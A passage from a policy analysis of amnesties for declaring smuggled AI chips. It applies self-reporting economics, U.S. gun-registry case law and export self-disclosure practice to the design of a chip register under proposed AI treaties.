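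In line with the draft treaty, Koopmanschap and Barten expect sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips to be much harder to detect, even if nobody is hiding them. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis of satellite images and that intelligence agencies may do better. They did not estimate probabilities, so the values of *p* below are guesses that follow the same pattern. The other figures come from the worked case. All dollar amounts scale with the number of chips, and the value of hiding is given per $20 million of chips.

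| H100-equivalents at one site | Assumed *p* | Value of hiding ($ millions) | Share of the sanction the amnesty must forgive | Would the holder surrender the chips for full forgiveness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 11.8 | 54% | No |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 35% | No |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | −6.5 | None | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | −22.1 | None | Yes |

On these assumptions, a private company with 10,000 chips in one building would declare them even without an amnesty, because it would probably be caught if it hid them. The amnesty matters for holders of hundreds or a few thousand chips. Smaller holders need more forgiveness to declare, because they have less to fear from a search.

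Smaller holdings don't always bring smaller sanctions, which makes small smugglers even harder to attract. A dealer with 64 smuggled chips may face the same prison sentence as one with 640. Suppose the sanction for past breaches stays equivalent to $15 million, every other amount in the worked case falls to a tenth, and *p* is 0.03. The authority would then have to forgive about 93 per cent of the sanction to get the dealer to declare. Forgiving only half wouldn't work, because the remaining sanction would still ruin the dealer, and declaring would make it certain instead of unlikely.

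A larger holder could try to imitate a small one by splitting its chips among several buildings. If 1,000 chips in one building have a 10 per cent chance of detection and 100 chips have a 3 per cent chance, splitting the 1,000 among ten buildings lowers the risk at each site but raises the chance that the authority finds at least one to 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. If a discovery costs the holder only that site's chips and penalties, splitting raises the value of hiding from 9.1 to 11.8, before the extra cost of running ten sites. If one discovery leads investigators to all ten, the value falls to about 2.8. Splitting therefore helps holders whose sites have no common staff, suppliers or accounts, which is difficult to arrange. Splitting also makes the chips less useful for a large training run.

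### The economics of self-reporting

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) is the standard analysis of why offenders turn themselves in. In its basic model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act. The authority examines each person with probability *p*, and anyone it catches pays a sanction *s*. A person therefore offends if the benefit of the act is at least the expected sanction, *ps*.

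The authority then offers a lower sanction, *r*, to anyone who confesses. An offender accepts if

*r* ≤ *ps*.

Kaplow and Shavell showed that the authority does best by setting the penalty for confessing, *r*, equal to the expected penalty for hiding, *ps* (the probability of being caught times the sanction). Offenders then confess, but the offence is no more attractive than before because its expected penalty has not changed. The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine the people who have confessed.

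For example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies hold smuggled chips, the sanction is $15 million, and the authority inspects one company in ten at a cost of $50,000 each. If it offers a $1.5 million settlement to any company that confesses, all 200 offenders accept, and it only needs to inspect one in ten of the remaining 800. This reduces the number of inspections from 100 to 80 and saves $1 million, while a company considering smuggling still faces an expected cost of $1.5 million.

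The discount in this example is 90 per cent. In general it is 1 − *p*, so the authority should offer the largest discounts to the offenders it is least likely to catch. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small for this reason. They noted that some offenders also stay silent because they underestimate the risk or the penalty, or because they don't know they have broken the law. A university that bought second-hand servers, for instance, may not know that an earlier owner exported them without a licence.

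An extended version of the model covers people who confess to a minor breach to hide a serious one. Suppose that confessing to a serious breach costs $3 million, confessing to a minor one costs $1 million, and a liar who is caught pays $15 million in total. A serious offender who confesses only to the minor breach saves $2 million but risks paying another $14 million, so the authority must examine at least one in seven of those who admit the minor breach to deter this. It must also examine at least one in five of those who admit nothing, but it need not examine anyone who admits the serious breach. A chip authority would likewise have to inspect some companies that had declared, because a company could declare 600 chips and hide another 40.

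How much enforcement effort a declaration saves depends on how the authority searches. In Kaplow and Shavell's main model, the authority examines people one by one, without knowing whether each has done anything. A confession saves more effort if the police already know of a crime, since they can stop looking for the culprit. But officers posted beside a road to catch speeding drivers must stay even if some drivers confess. Customs checks are like the roadside patrol, so a port needs about as many officers after an amnesty as before. If an authority is looking for a particular missing chip by its serial number, however, declaring that chip ends the search.

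Processing confessions costs money too. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, if an inspection costs *c*, each payment costs *d* to collect, and *p* is the chance of inspection without a confession, self-reporting saves money only when *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*d*. With inspections at $50,000 and *p* at 0.1, each confession must cost less than about $5,600 to process. An authority could pay more than that for chip declarations, because it also wants the information for its register, but requiring a long form from every owner of a few old cards could still cost more than it is worth.

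Later economists relaxed several of these assumptions. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, considered harm that an offender can clean up after the act. A polluter who confesses always cleans up to the efficient extent, while one who stays silent cleans up only if caught. Innes also found that the government could threaten silent offenders with stiffer penalties at no cost, and so deter offenses equally well with less enforcement effort.

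For chips, the equivalent of cleaning up is bringing them under whatever monitoring the law requires. A declaration gives the authority that benefit the same day, instead of years later or never. This is a good reason to forgive more than Kaplow and Shavell's formula would suggest, particularly if the authority cares more about what happens to the chips next than about punishing whoever smuggled them.

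Innes's second paper, *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* (2000), drops the assumption that every offender is equally likely to be caught. Under the best scheme, only offenders with a high enough risk of being caught then report themselves. This is much closer to the situation with chips, where a site with 10,000 chips and a site with 100 face very different risks of detection. Offenders who confess also don't spend money on avoiding detection, an advantage that Innes identified in 2001 and that *Fairness and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Friehe, 2006) describes. In the worked case, that spending is the $1 million cost of concealment, which is pure waste for society.

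### How a one-time window differs from the model

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people deciding whether to offend already know that confessing will reduce their fine. The authority still has to fine those who confess, or more people would offend. A registration window forgives acts already committed. If nobody expected the window, it cannot have encouraged those acts, so the authority can waive the fine entirely without losing any deterrence. This advantage lasts only as long as holders don't expect another amnesty.

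The model also treats the offence as over once the offender has paid. A chip holder who declares still has the chips, and the authority now knows where they are, so the rule *r* ≤ *ps* is not enough to predict what a holder will do. Under a full amnesty *r* is zero, and the rule predicts that every offender will come forward, but the holder in the worked case hides if the authority would confiscate the declared chips. A fearful holder may hide even if it only suspects that confiscation will come later.

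An amnesty also differs from a permanent self-reporting scheme in having a deadline. Feess and Walzl's *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* studies offenders who learn more about their chance of being caught after committing the crime. Under a permanent scheme, they can wait for that information before deciding whether to confess.

Suppose a permanent scheme forgives half the sanction in the worked case. Declaring is then worth 11.3 and hiding 9.1, so a holder who had to choose today would declare. But the holder expects to learn soon whether its former distributor is cooperating with the police. If it is, *p* will be 0.18 and hiding will be worth 6.0, so the holder will declare. If it isn't, *p* will be 0.02 and hiding will be worth 12.2, so the holder will hide. If the two outcomes are equally likely and the risk of discovery in the meantime is negligible, waiting is worth the average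 of 11.3 and 12.2, or about 11.8. The holder therefore waits, and in half of all cases never declares. A deadline before the news arrives removes the option to wait, which is an argument for a short window even when its terms are no better than those of a permanent scheme.

### Whether a register would collect only harmless chips

Holders with little to hide have the least reason not to register, so a register might list mostly harmless chips and miss the dangerous ones. Some evidence for this comes from American pollution law. Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that discover, disclose and correct their own violations. The agency cited the number of companies that came forward as a sign of success.

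*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations that those companies disclosed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with violations that the agency found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the disclosed violations, but only 17.0 per cent of the others. The fines that the agency would have charged before any discount also suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious. In one set of 600 violations that the agency publicised, 511 concerned a telephone company's failure to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

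According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, the agency itself said by 2008 that many of the disclosures concerned minor paperwork problems, although a few serious cases had led to fines of millions of dollars. The agency then announced changes to attract reports of violations that were harming people or the environment.

This is good evidence that a voluntary disclosure program can produce impressive statistics while missing many serious violations. It is weaker evidence about a chip amnesty, because the EPA policy excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm. Companies also had to pay back whatever they had gained by breaking the law, and they could not enforce the promised discount because the policy was only a guideline. A chip amnesty that excluded large-scale smuggling would probably also draw mostly disclosures of minor violations.

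A register can help to find dangerous chips even if none of their holders declares, because each harmless chip declared leaves the authority fewer to search for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They thought much of the remaining 4.5 million could probably be traced too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If lawful owners declared the other 3.5 million, investigators would have less than a quarter as many chips to look for.

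Removing declared items from a list narrows the search more when the list is of chips than when it is of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. If 1,000 such sites existed and 950 declared their contents, inspectors could realistically visit the other 50. But a hidden data centre that draws 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, looks like any mid-sized business, and there are millions of those. Even if 30,000 small data centres declared, removing them from a list of 3 million businesses would leave 99 per cent of the list.

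A register also makes it easier to convict a holder once the chips are found. Without one, a prosecutor who discovers smuggled processors in a warehouse has to show how they got there and that the current holder knew. If the law makes unregistered possession an offence in itself, the prosecutor only has to show that the holder has the chips and that they aren't on the register. Friehe's model separates the chance of detecting an offender from the chance of a conviction, and the possession offence raises the chance of a conviction.

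Suppose that the authority has a 20 per cent chance of finding the chips in the worked case, but can prove smuggling only half the time. Without a register, hiding is worth $10.1 million (14 − 1 − 0.1 × (15 + 14)). If the law also punishes unregistered possession with the $10 million penalty and seizure, and the prosecutor can prove that offence 95 per cent of the time, the value of hiding falls to about $6.9 million, even though the authority is no better at finding chips. That is still more than the $3.8 million from declaring without forgiveness, so the new offence would make hiding less attractive but would not replace the amnesty.

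Neither advantage matters much if the authority stops looking when the window closes, because no police would then be working through the shorter list of suspects. The possession offence is also weak against a shell company that owns nothing except the chips. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the largest possible sanction is the offender's wealth, so such a company can lose only the hardware. If neither fine can be collected and no individual is liable, hiding in the worked case is worth 11.6 instead of 9.1.

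The reply to the objection fails most clearly when the missing holder is a government. A state does not prosecute itself for unregistered possession, and it can keep foreign inspectors out of its buildings. A smaller list of missing chips would still help other governments judge how large a secret project could be. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so untraceable chips as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But that limit is not very reassuring, and a state that made its own chips could exceed it.

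How serious the objection is therefore depends on what the register is for. The objection is fairly weak if the aim is to stop private companies from secretly training frontier models, since that takes many chips. It is stronger for export enforcement, and strongest for an arms-control treaty between governments that distrust each other.

### Ageing hardware

AI chips lose value quickly because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so an owner of old chips pays more to do the same work than competitors with newer ones. How far resale prices will fall is harder to predict, since a shortage can keep old chips expensive.

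If the authority confiscates declared chips, holders have less to lose by declaring old ones and so are readier to do it. This does not hold if the authority lets them keep the chips and forgives only part of the sanction. Suppose that the chips in the worked case lose 30 per cent of their value each year, while the penalties stay the same. After two years they are worth 9.8 million if declared and 6.9 million if hidden.

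| | New chips | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding ($ millions) | 9.1 | 2.7 |
| Declaring with no forgiveness ($ millions) | 3.8 | −6.4 |
| Declaring with full forgiveness ($ millions) | 18.8 | 8.6 |
| Share of the sanction the amnesty must forgive | 35% | 60% |
| Chance of detection needed if the authority confiscates the chips | 34% | 19% |

The legal risk stays the same as the chips lose value. Two years later, the holder would have to confess to the same $15 million breach to legalise chips worth half as much. The benefit of operating openly would have fallen from $6 million to about $3 million, so the authority would have to forgive more of the sanction to make declaring worthwhile. A government that spends two years drafting its law would therefore need to offer better terms than it would have at the start, unless it wanted the chips surrendered.

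Holders of old chips can also destroy them instead of declaring or hiding them. This removes the risk of a possession charge, and perhaps the best evidence of the earlier breach. The authority would not know the chips were gone and might spend years looking for them. Forgiving holders who can prove they destroyed their chips would avoid this.

Ageing limits the damage from a failed amnesty. If chips last four years and every new chip is registered immediately, most of those hidden when the window closed will be out of use four years later. Waiting for that would still be a poor strategy for a treaty meant to prevent dangerous AI systems. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous capability, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, so a hidden cluster can become more dangerous even as its commercial value falls.

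### Suppliers and employees

To keep a data centre running, its operator has to buy cooling equipment, networking parts and replacements for broken chips, and may need software updates from the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues note that suppliers' documents could help to reveal hidden data centres, so each purchase makes discovery more likely. But if the operator avoids those suppliers, broken chips stay out of use for longer.

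Both effects favour declaration. If a lack of parts and support reduced the hidden chips' value in the worked case from $14 million to $10 million, the authority would have to forgive only about 11 per cent of the sanction instead of 35 per cent. Hidden chips would lose less value where a black market in repairs already exists or a domestic manufacturer is willing to supply unregistered sites.

The risk that an employee reports hidden chips grows with time and with the number of employees who know about them. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the chips in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports within three years is then 14 per cent with five such people and 45 per cent with 20. In the worked case, 45 per cent is more than enough to make even surrendering the chips better than hiding them. The true probabilities are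 unknown and would depend on pay, loyalty and fear, but a large site has more people to keep quiet than a container with 100 chips.

A company can also increase its own risk by finding out what hardware it has. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe this problem for pollution. An internal audit can prompt an unhappy employee to go to the regulator, and a court can order loyal employees to testify about what the audit found. A cloud company that suspects some of its servers were smuggled might therefore prefer not to check their serial numbers. An amnesty makes checking safer, but only until the deadline. A company that begins its inventory in the last week could find proof of a breach too late to declare it.

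Employees who helped with the smuggling have their own reasons to stay silent. Angelucci and Han modelled corporate crime in which the authority offers lighter sanctions to employees who report their own misconduct. In their model, offering a sanction lower than the one an employee expects from staying silent increases deterrence without more audits, even though it makes the crime more tempting. If employees are risk-neutral, the best policy is to forgive them completely. For chips, this suggests that an amnesty should let individual employees come forward even when their employer doesn't. A director considering hiding the chips would then face the risk that any technician or accountant involved might report them in exchange for a pardon.

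## What the amnesty forgives and whether holders can rely on it

The worked case treated forgiveness as a single number, *a*, the share of the sanction that the amnesty cancels. In practice a holder faces several risks, and different officials control them. Prosecutors may agree not to charge a smuggler, but the export agency can still fine him, customs can still bill him for unpaid import duty, and the chips may still be seized.

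### Five promises

| Promise | Who could give it in the United States | What the holder would still risk |
|---|---|---|
| No prosecution | The Justice Department as a policy, or Congress by law | Fines, seizure and charges abroad |
| Use immunity | Congress | Prosecution on other evidence |
| No fine or back duty | The Commerce Department for export fines, customs for duty, or Congress for both | Prosecution |
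| No confiscation | Congress | Later limits on how the chips may run |
| Protection for suppliers and employees | The same bodies, if they name these people | Anything the holder's own promise leaves out |

Use immunity is weaker than a promise not to prosecute. Prosecutors may not show the declaration to a jury, but they can still bring charges based on other evidence, such as the distributor's emails. The strength of the protection depends largely on whether they may use the declaration to find that evidence. In *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board*, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a law that required Communist Party members to register. It found the law's immunity clause inadequate because officials could still use a registration as an investigative lead. A chip amnesty with the same gap would protect a smuggler little, because investigators could trace the serial numbers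 in the declaration. The law would have to bar evidence that officials found by using the declaration. Keeping the register away from investigators and logging everyone who consults it would also help, because a court could then check where the evidence came from.

No country can make any of these promises on another's behalf. For example, two German subsidiaries of the German company Robert Bosch sold sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei. The goods were made and shipped outside the United States, but American export law covered them because of the equipment in the factories that made them, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*. A German amnesty would not have reduced Bosch's liability in the United States.

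Malaysia has the same difficulty. It could promise not to punish anyone who declared smuggled chips, but American prosecutors could use the register to identify suspects. The US export rule of November 2026 also requires a licence for many shipments of advanced chips to or within Malaysia, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Malaysian holder might therefore need American permission to sell its declared chips to another company in Malaysia. Malaysia could refuse to share the declarations, but holders would be safer if the United States agreed in advance to honour the amnesty.

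### The American machine-gun register

The United States has already tried to make people register things that they had often acquired illegally. The National Firearms Act of 1934 taxed the making and transfer of machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and required their registration, according to *National Firearms Act* by ATF, the federal firearms bureau. By the 1960s, people who had followed the Act's rules when they made, imported or bought such a gun did not have to register it again, so the duty fell mainly on people who had broken those rules. They had to tell the Treasury who they were, where they kept the gun and whether they had been convicted of a felony. If they didn't, they could go to prison.

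In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Miles Haynes's conviction for possessing an unregistered short-barrelled shotgun, because registering it would have forced him to give evidence against himself. The government pointed out that some people had to register without having broken any rule, such as someone who found a lost gun. The Court accepted this and so did not strike down the register, but it thought such cases uncommon. It held that anyone who properly claimed the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination would have a complete defence to charges of failing to register a gun or possessing an unregistered one.

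The government had also asked the Court to save the law by limiting what officials could do with the information. The Court declined, noting that another statute required tax offices to give prosecutors, on request, the names of people who had paid a related tax.

Later that year, Congress wrote the limits itself in a law that barred the use of registration information as evidence against the registrant in a criminal case over any violation up to the time of filing. The law also opened an amnesty from 2 November to 1 December 1968, according to The Truth About Guns, a website for gun owners. After that, only people who lawfully made or imported such a gun could register it. Anyone else who wanted one had to wait for the seller to file an application with the buyer's fingerprints and photograph.

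In *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about unregistered hand grenades, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new system. The Court found that the law fully protected people from incriminating themselves over past or present breaches, and noted that officials did not share the information with other federal, state or local agencies. The protection did not extend to later crimes. A chip amnesty could set the same limit. A holder that declared 600 chips in March and smuggled 50 of them to another country in May would then be protected only for what it did up to the declaration.

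Freed also shows why holders need good paperwork. The Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove any specific intent to possess an unregistered weapon, so an error in the register could expose an honest owner to prosecution. Larson reported in Small Arms Review, a collectors' magazine, that in 1999 Congress considered encouraging ATF to hold a new amnesty to correct errors in the gun register, and that ATF replied with a list of ten disadvantages.

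Holders may not be able to rely on an official's approval either. In December 1934 a tax collector in Oklahoma approved the registration of a silencer under the original Act, which had given owners 60 days to register. According to the gun magazine Recoil, the registration did not comply with the terms of that 60-day period. A chip law could avoid this problem by making the authority's receipt conclusive proof of registration unless the holder had lied.

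The 1968 law was hardest on people who missed the amnesty. Shea, also writing in Small Arms Review, argued that the amnesty was too short and too little known, and that families afraid of prison still hide guns that veterans brought home. Shea is advocating another amnesty, but it is true that the owner of such a gun cannot register it, even if he wants to. A chip law should give a company that discovers a smuggled server after the deadline some legal option, even if it is only the right to surrender the server without being prosecuted.

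### What the gun cases mean for companies

Most AI chips belong to companies, and companies have no privilege against self-incrimination in US law. Congress could therefore order a cloud company to declare its smuggled chips and let prosecutors use the declaration against it. The company could not rely on Haynes, although a dealer who owned 64 chips in his own name could try to.

Even the dealer might lose if every large holder had to register, because the chip register would then look more like ordinary regulation. The Court in Haynes stressed that the gun register's questions were aimed at "a highly selective group inherently suspect of criminal activities". It contrasted them with the questions in ordinary regulation, such as those on a tax return, which most people can answer without confessing to anything. A chip register that excused everyone with valid export papers would repeat the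 gun law's mistake, because only smugglers and a few unlucky buyers would have to register. Lawmakers would do better to require everyone to register, which the authority needs anyway if it wants to count the existing stock.

Any use immunity for companies would therefore be Congress's choice, made to get more declarations. It is a good choice if smugglers would otherwise hide. Forcing companies to confess may be constitutional, but in the worked case a holder that expects the full sanction does not declare.

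The people who run the company still have their own privilege against self-incrimination, and they decide whether the company declares its chips. A director who arranged the smuggling has little reason to approve a declaration that protects only the company. The amnesty therefore has to cover the director too, or at least stop prosecutors from using the company's declaration against him.

### How companies disclose export breaches now

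American law already has a permanent scheme for companies to report their own export breaches. Under its *Voluntary self-disclosure* rules, BIS counts a report in the company's favour when it decides on a fine. If a company finds a significant breach of its own and deliberately doesn't report it, BIS counts that against the company.

For a minor breach, such as a small error in an export filing, the company sends a short account. BIS generally responds within 60 days, either saying it will take no action or sending a warning letter. For a significant breach, the company notifies BIS as soon as possible, then has 180 days to deliver a full account, with documents and the names and addresses of everyone involved, at home or abroad. A cloud company would have to identify the distributor who sold it the chips and perhaps the employee who ordered them. BIS also recommends reviewing the past five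 years of exports.

The scheme has several gaps from the holder's point of view:

- The company gets credit only if its report arrives before any US agency has learned much the same thing elsewhere and begun to investigate, and the company may have no way of knowing whether that has happened.
- BIS decides how much the disclosure is worth, and may decide that other facts outweigh it.
- BIS can still send the case to the Justice Department for prosecution.
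- The rules create no rights that the company could enforce in court.
- An employee cannot make the disclosure for the company without senior management's full knowledge and approval.

Under its own policy, the Justice Department has since March 2026 generally declined to prosecute a company that reports its misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. If the misconduct is too serious or widespread for that, a company that meets the other conditions can expect a non-prosecution agreement and a fine at least 50 per cent below the bottom of the usual range, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies To Export Control* (2026). But a company that reports only to BIS generally earns no credit from the Justice Department, according to Mondaq.

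In its letter *Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), the Department of Justice declined to prosecute Bosch over four years of unlicensed sales to Huawei, but the company had to give up the $11.4 million of pre-tax profit it made on them. The letter does not protect any individuals, and prosecutors can reopen the case if they learn something that changes their assessment.

BIS (2026) then fined Bosch $36.2 million. Because each agency gave credit for payments to the other, that was also about the total Bosch owed, roughly three times its profit. Bosch owed this much even though it had reported itself and, according to the prosecutors, added 66 people to its trade compliance staff. It also maintained that it had not broken the law wilfully, which a smuggler could not plausibly claim.

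The fine was half the value of the goods. Exyte, a German engineering company that also disclosed its breaches, paid $1.5 million over goods worth about $2.85 million, or about half. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making machines, paid about $252 million over equipment worth $118 million, or more than twice its value. Torres Trade Law's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026), which describes the last two cases, mentions no self-disclosure by Applied Materials. The three cases differ in other ways, so disclosure may explain only part of the gap.

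The holder in the worked case has $20 million of chips and faces a $15 million sanction. If settlements are typically half the chips' value, a settlement would reduce the sanction to $10 million. Declaring would then be worth $8.8 million, slightly less than the $9.1 million from hiding. The $8.8 million is optimistic, because it assumes that BIS lets the holder keep using the chips and that nobody goes to prison.

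Some evidence suggests that better terms bring in more reports. BIS said in 2024 that disclosures of significant breaches rose by nearly 30 per cent in the year after it announced new incentives. This is the agency's own before-and-after comparison, and companies may also have reported more because there were more export rules to break.

Penalties have since risen from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Higher penalties may discourage companies from disclosing. If disclosure halves the penalty and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, each extra $1 million of penalty adds $500,000 to the cost of disclosing but $100,000 to the expected cost of hiding. The law firm Troutman made a similar point about Exyte, saying that more companies may deal with their breaches privately if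 the government punishes self-disclosure more aggressively.

### A company that finds smuggled chips in its racks

Suppose a cloud company in Singapore buys 64 second-hand H100s for about $2 million, then checks their serial numbers and discovers that someone exported them from the United States without a licence. The company did not smuggle the chips and had no reason to suspect that anyone had.

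The company's legal position gets worse when it learns that its chips were illegally exported. The export rules prohibit anyone who knows that an item was illegally exported from using it or continuing certain other dealings with it. The company can tell BIS what it has found and ask for permission to keep using the chips. That permission would make further use legal, but it would not excuse anything that happened earlier, and the company may still need separate authorisation to sell the chips. It can also send them back to the United States, which requires only a notification, but it would then lose $2 million of hardware because of a crime somebody else committed.

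An amnesty could remove this reason not to check by treating the declaration itself as permission. A holder who reported the serial numbers within the window could keep running those chips in the same building, subject to the register's conditions, without waiting for an official reply.

The permission would have to extend to the company's suppliers. Without it, a chip maker that knew a server had been smuggled would have good reason to refuse to repair it, and declared chips would lose much of their advantage over hidden ones. In October 2026 the software company Lambda Research settled 66 alleged export breaches for $2 million. According to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026), some of the alleged breaches involved maintenance and automatic updates for customers on US restricted lists.

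### Whether the register becomes a confiscation list

Forgiveness does not reduce holders' fear that the government will later take registered chips or restrict their use. This fear is part of the term *qL* in the holder's choice.

Gun owners have had the same fear for decades. Williams (2026), in *Threat to American Freedom*, claimed that the 1934 Act was meant as a stepping stone towards registering and taxing all firearms. But the federal register has existed for more than 90 years without growing into a general register of American guns. This is mildly reassuring, although Williams credits political opposition from gun-rights advocates, not the text of the law, with containing it. Canada, however, banned weapons that their owners had already registered.

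Chip holders have more reason for this fear than most gun owners, because people who propose chip registers often say openly that they want to do more than list chips. Convergence Analysis expected a register to make further controls easier, as did Aarne and Petrie, and the draft treaty on superintelligence would move most chips to monitored sites. A government that wanted any of this could not honestly tell holders that registration would change nothing.

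The government could promise something narrower and put it in a statute, since officials can withdraw a policy at any time. The statute could list the purposes for which the government may use the register, make it a crime to disclose an entry for any other purpose, and require the authority to delete entries once the chips are scrapped. Those rules would help protect holders from leaks and prosecution, but would protect them less from confiscation, because the next legislature could repeal them.

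Compensation is a stronger safeguard. The government could sign an agreement with each holder, promising to pay the market value of any declared chips that it later seized or banned. A later legislature might still order a seizure or ban, but the government would then have to pay or defend itself in court for breaking the agreement. Suppose a lawful holder with $20 million of chips thinks there is an even chance that the government will take them all if it declares them. Its expected loss from declaring is $10 million, and it would rather hide the chips once that loss reaches $9.2 million. If it believes the government would pay 80 per cent of their value, the expected loss falls to $2 million and it declares them.

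This promise is easier to keep for chips than for guns. The guns of Shea's veterans still work after half a century, so a gun owner has to trust every legislature that sits in his lifetime. Chips that lose 30 per cent of their value each year are worth about a quarter of their original price after four years, so their holder mostly has to trust the present government and the next one.

Even with this safeguard, a company may lose far more than the price of its hardware if new restrictions stop it from training a model that its competitors abroad are free to train. No government is likely to insure it against that loss. Where courts don't reliably enforce contracts against the state, holders have little reason to believe any of these promises.

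### Whether it is fair to forgive smugglers

An amnesty that lets companies keep smuggled chips and the profits from them rewards those companies for breaking the law. Suppose two companies wanted the same restricted chips in 2025. One applied for a licence, was refused and lost customers to the other, which had bought from a smuggler. If the second company receives an amnesty, the first will have less reason to comply next time. It is also hard to justify imprisoning some people for smuggling while letting others who did the same thing keep their chips because they registered them.

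The usual defence of forgiving a smuggler is that refusing does not punish him if the authority would probably never find him. He keeps the chips and the profits anyway, and the government doesn't know where the chips are. This is a convincing reason to spare him prison, but a much less convincing reason to let him keep the money.

The authority can often waive prosecution without letting the holder keep all its profit from the breach. In the worked case, the holder declares as long as the remaining sanction is no more than about $9.7 million. The authority could therefore promise not to prosecute, charge the holder its profit up to that amount, and still get the declaration. Bosch had to surrender its profits to avoid prosecution, and the Environmental Protection Agency's disclosure policy had a similar condition. The company that lost customers to the holder would still have reason to complain,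 but the holder would not keep all the profit it made from them.

A charge of this kind works badly for small holders, who may need almost complete forgiveness to come forward. The authority would have to decide whether registering a few hundred more chips justified letting those smugglers off with almost no penalty. For export enforcement, it may not. For a treaty meant to prevent the secret training of dangerous models, small holders matter less, so the government could insist on payment.

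## Setting the scope, deadline and inducements of the window

An amnesty law also has to state which chips it covers, how long holders have to register them and what they get for coming forward. The most detailed starting point is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. The treaty would give each government 120 days to locate every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and submit a register of those clusters. Governments would then update their registers at least every 90 days.

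Neither the draft treaty's article on registering chips nor its appendix on finding them includes an amnesty for past breaches. The appendix suggests that governments buy chips from their holders, but a smuggler who accepted would have to admit to smuggling to be paid. The treaty would bind governments rather than companies, so each government could add an amnesty in its own law.

### Which chips count

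The draft treaty scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 15,840. A chip that scores 7,920 counts as half an H100, and a cluster of 33 such chips is over the limit. This rule works for chips that nobody has designed yet, but a small company has to do arithmetic to find out whether the law applies to it.

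A list of chip models is simpler. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting from the US export-control definition of AI chips. After the US updated that definition in 2023, smuggling replaced legal workarounds, which they take as a sign that it covers the right chips. It suits an amnesty particularly well because the chips people need amnesty for are mostly the controlled ones. Washington can change its definition at any time, so a foreign legislature should copy the list as it stands on a particular day.

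Gaming cards are the hardest case in setting the scope. Aarne and Petrie say that the best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre chips, and may be better value. They would still exempt gaming cards because large companies avoid them for legal and practical reasons, there are probably too few in the world to build a frontier-scale cluster, and a buyer who tried would be conspicuous. If these obstacles weren't enough, officials could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers.

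The draft treaty is stricter because it counts any hardware that someone could effectively repurpose for AI, so a warehouse full of gaming cards would be a cluster. A law could combine the two approaches fairly easily by counting gaming cards only when one building contains a lot of them, which would leave out the cards in people's homes. If it covered every card, millions of people would have to register, most of them wouldn't know they had to, and the compliance rate would mean very little.

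### The smallest holding that counts

MIRI's researchers chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because that many chips would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, the level at which the treaty would start to monitor training, and two years to reach the level it would ban. They also chose it because few individuals own that many chips and they expected a lower limit to be harder to enforce, though they thought a limit of 8 might become necessary. Other proposals set higher limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would begin licensing at 10¹⁷ operations per second, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) at 10¹⁸. Those speeds correspond to roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s.

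The choice determines which smugglers the amnesty can reach and how easily a holder can avoid it by spreading chips over several sites.

| Minimum holding | A dealer with 64 chips | Aperia's 22 servers (about 176 chips) | Sites needed to keep 1,000 chips exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 16 | Must declare | Must declare | 63 |
| More than 100 | Exempt | Must declare | 10 |
| More than 1,000 | Exempt | Exempt | 1 |

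Aarne and Petrie argue for a low threshold on the grounds that a register costs little to run. Baker and colleagues limit their verification methods to projects that use thousands of chips, so as not to intrude on smaller ones. Both positions are reasonable, because registration is much less intrusive than verification. An owner can declare 20 chips on a form, but proving what they computed could require a monitoring device in the server room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives another reason to start with a low threshold. Several sites with about 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large training run, so a government may later need to know about sites that look unimportant today.

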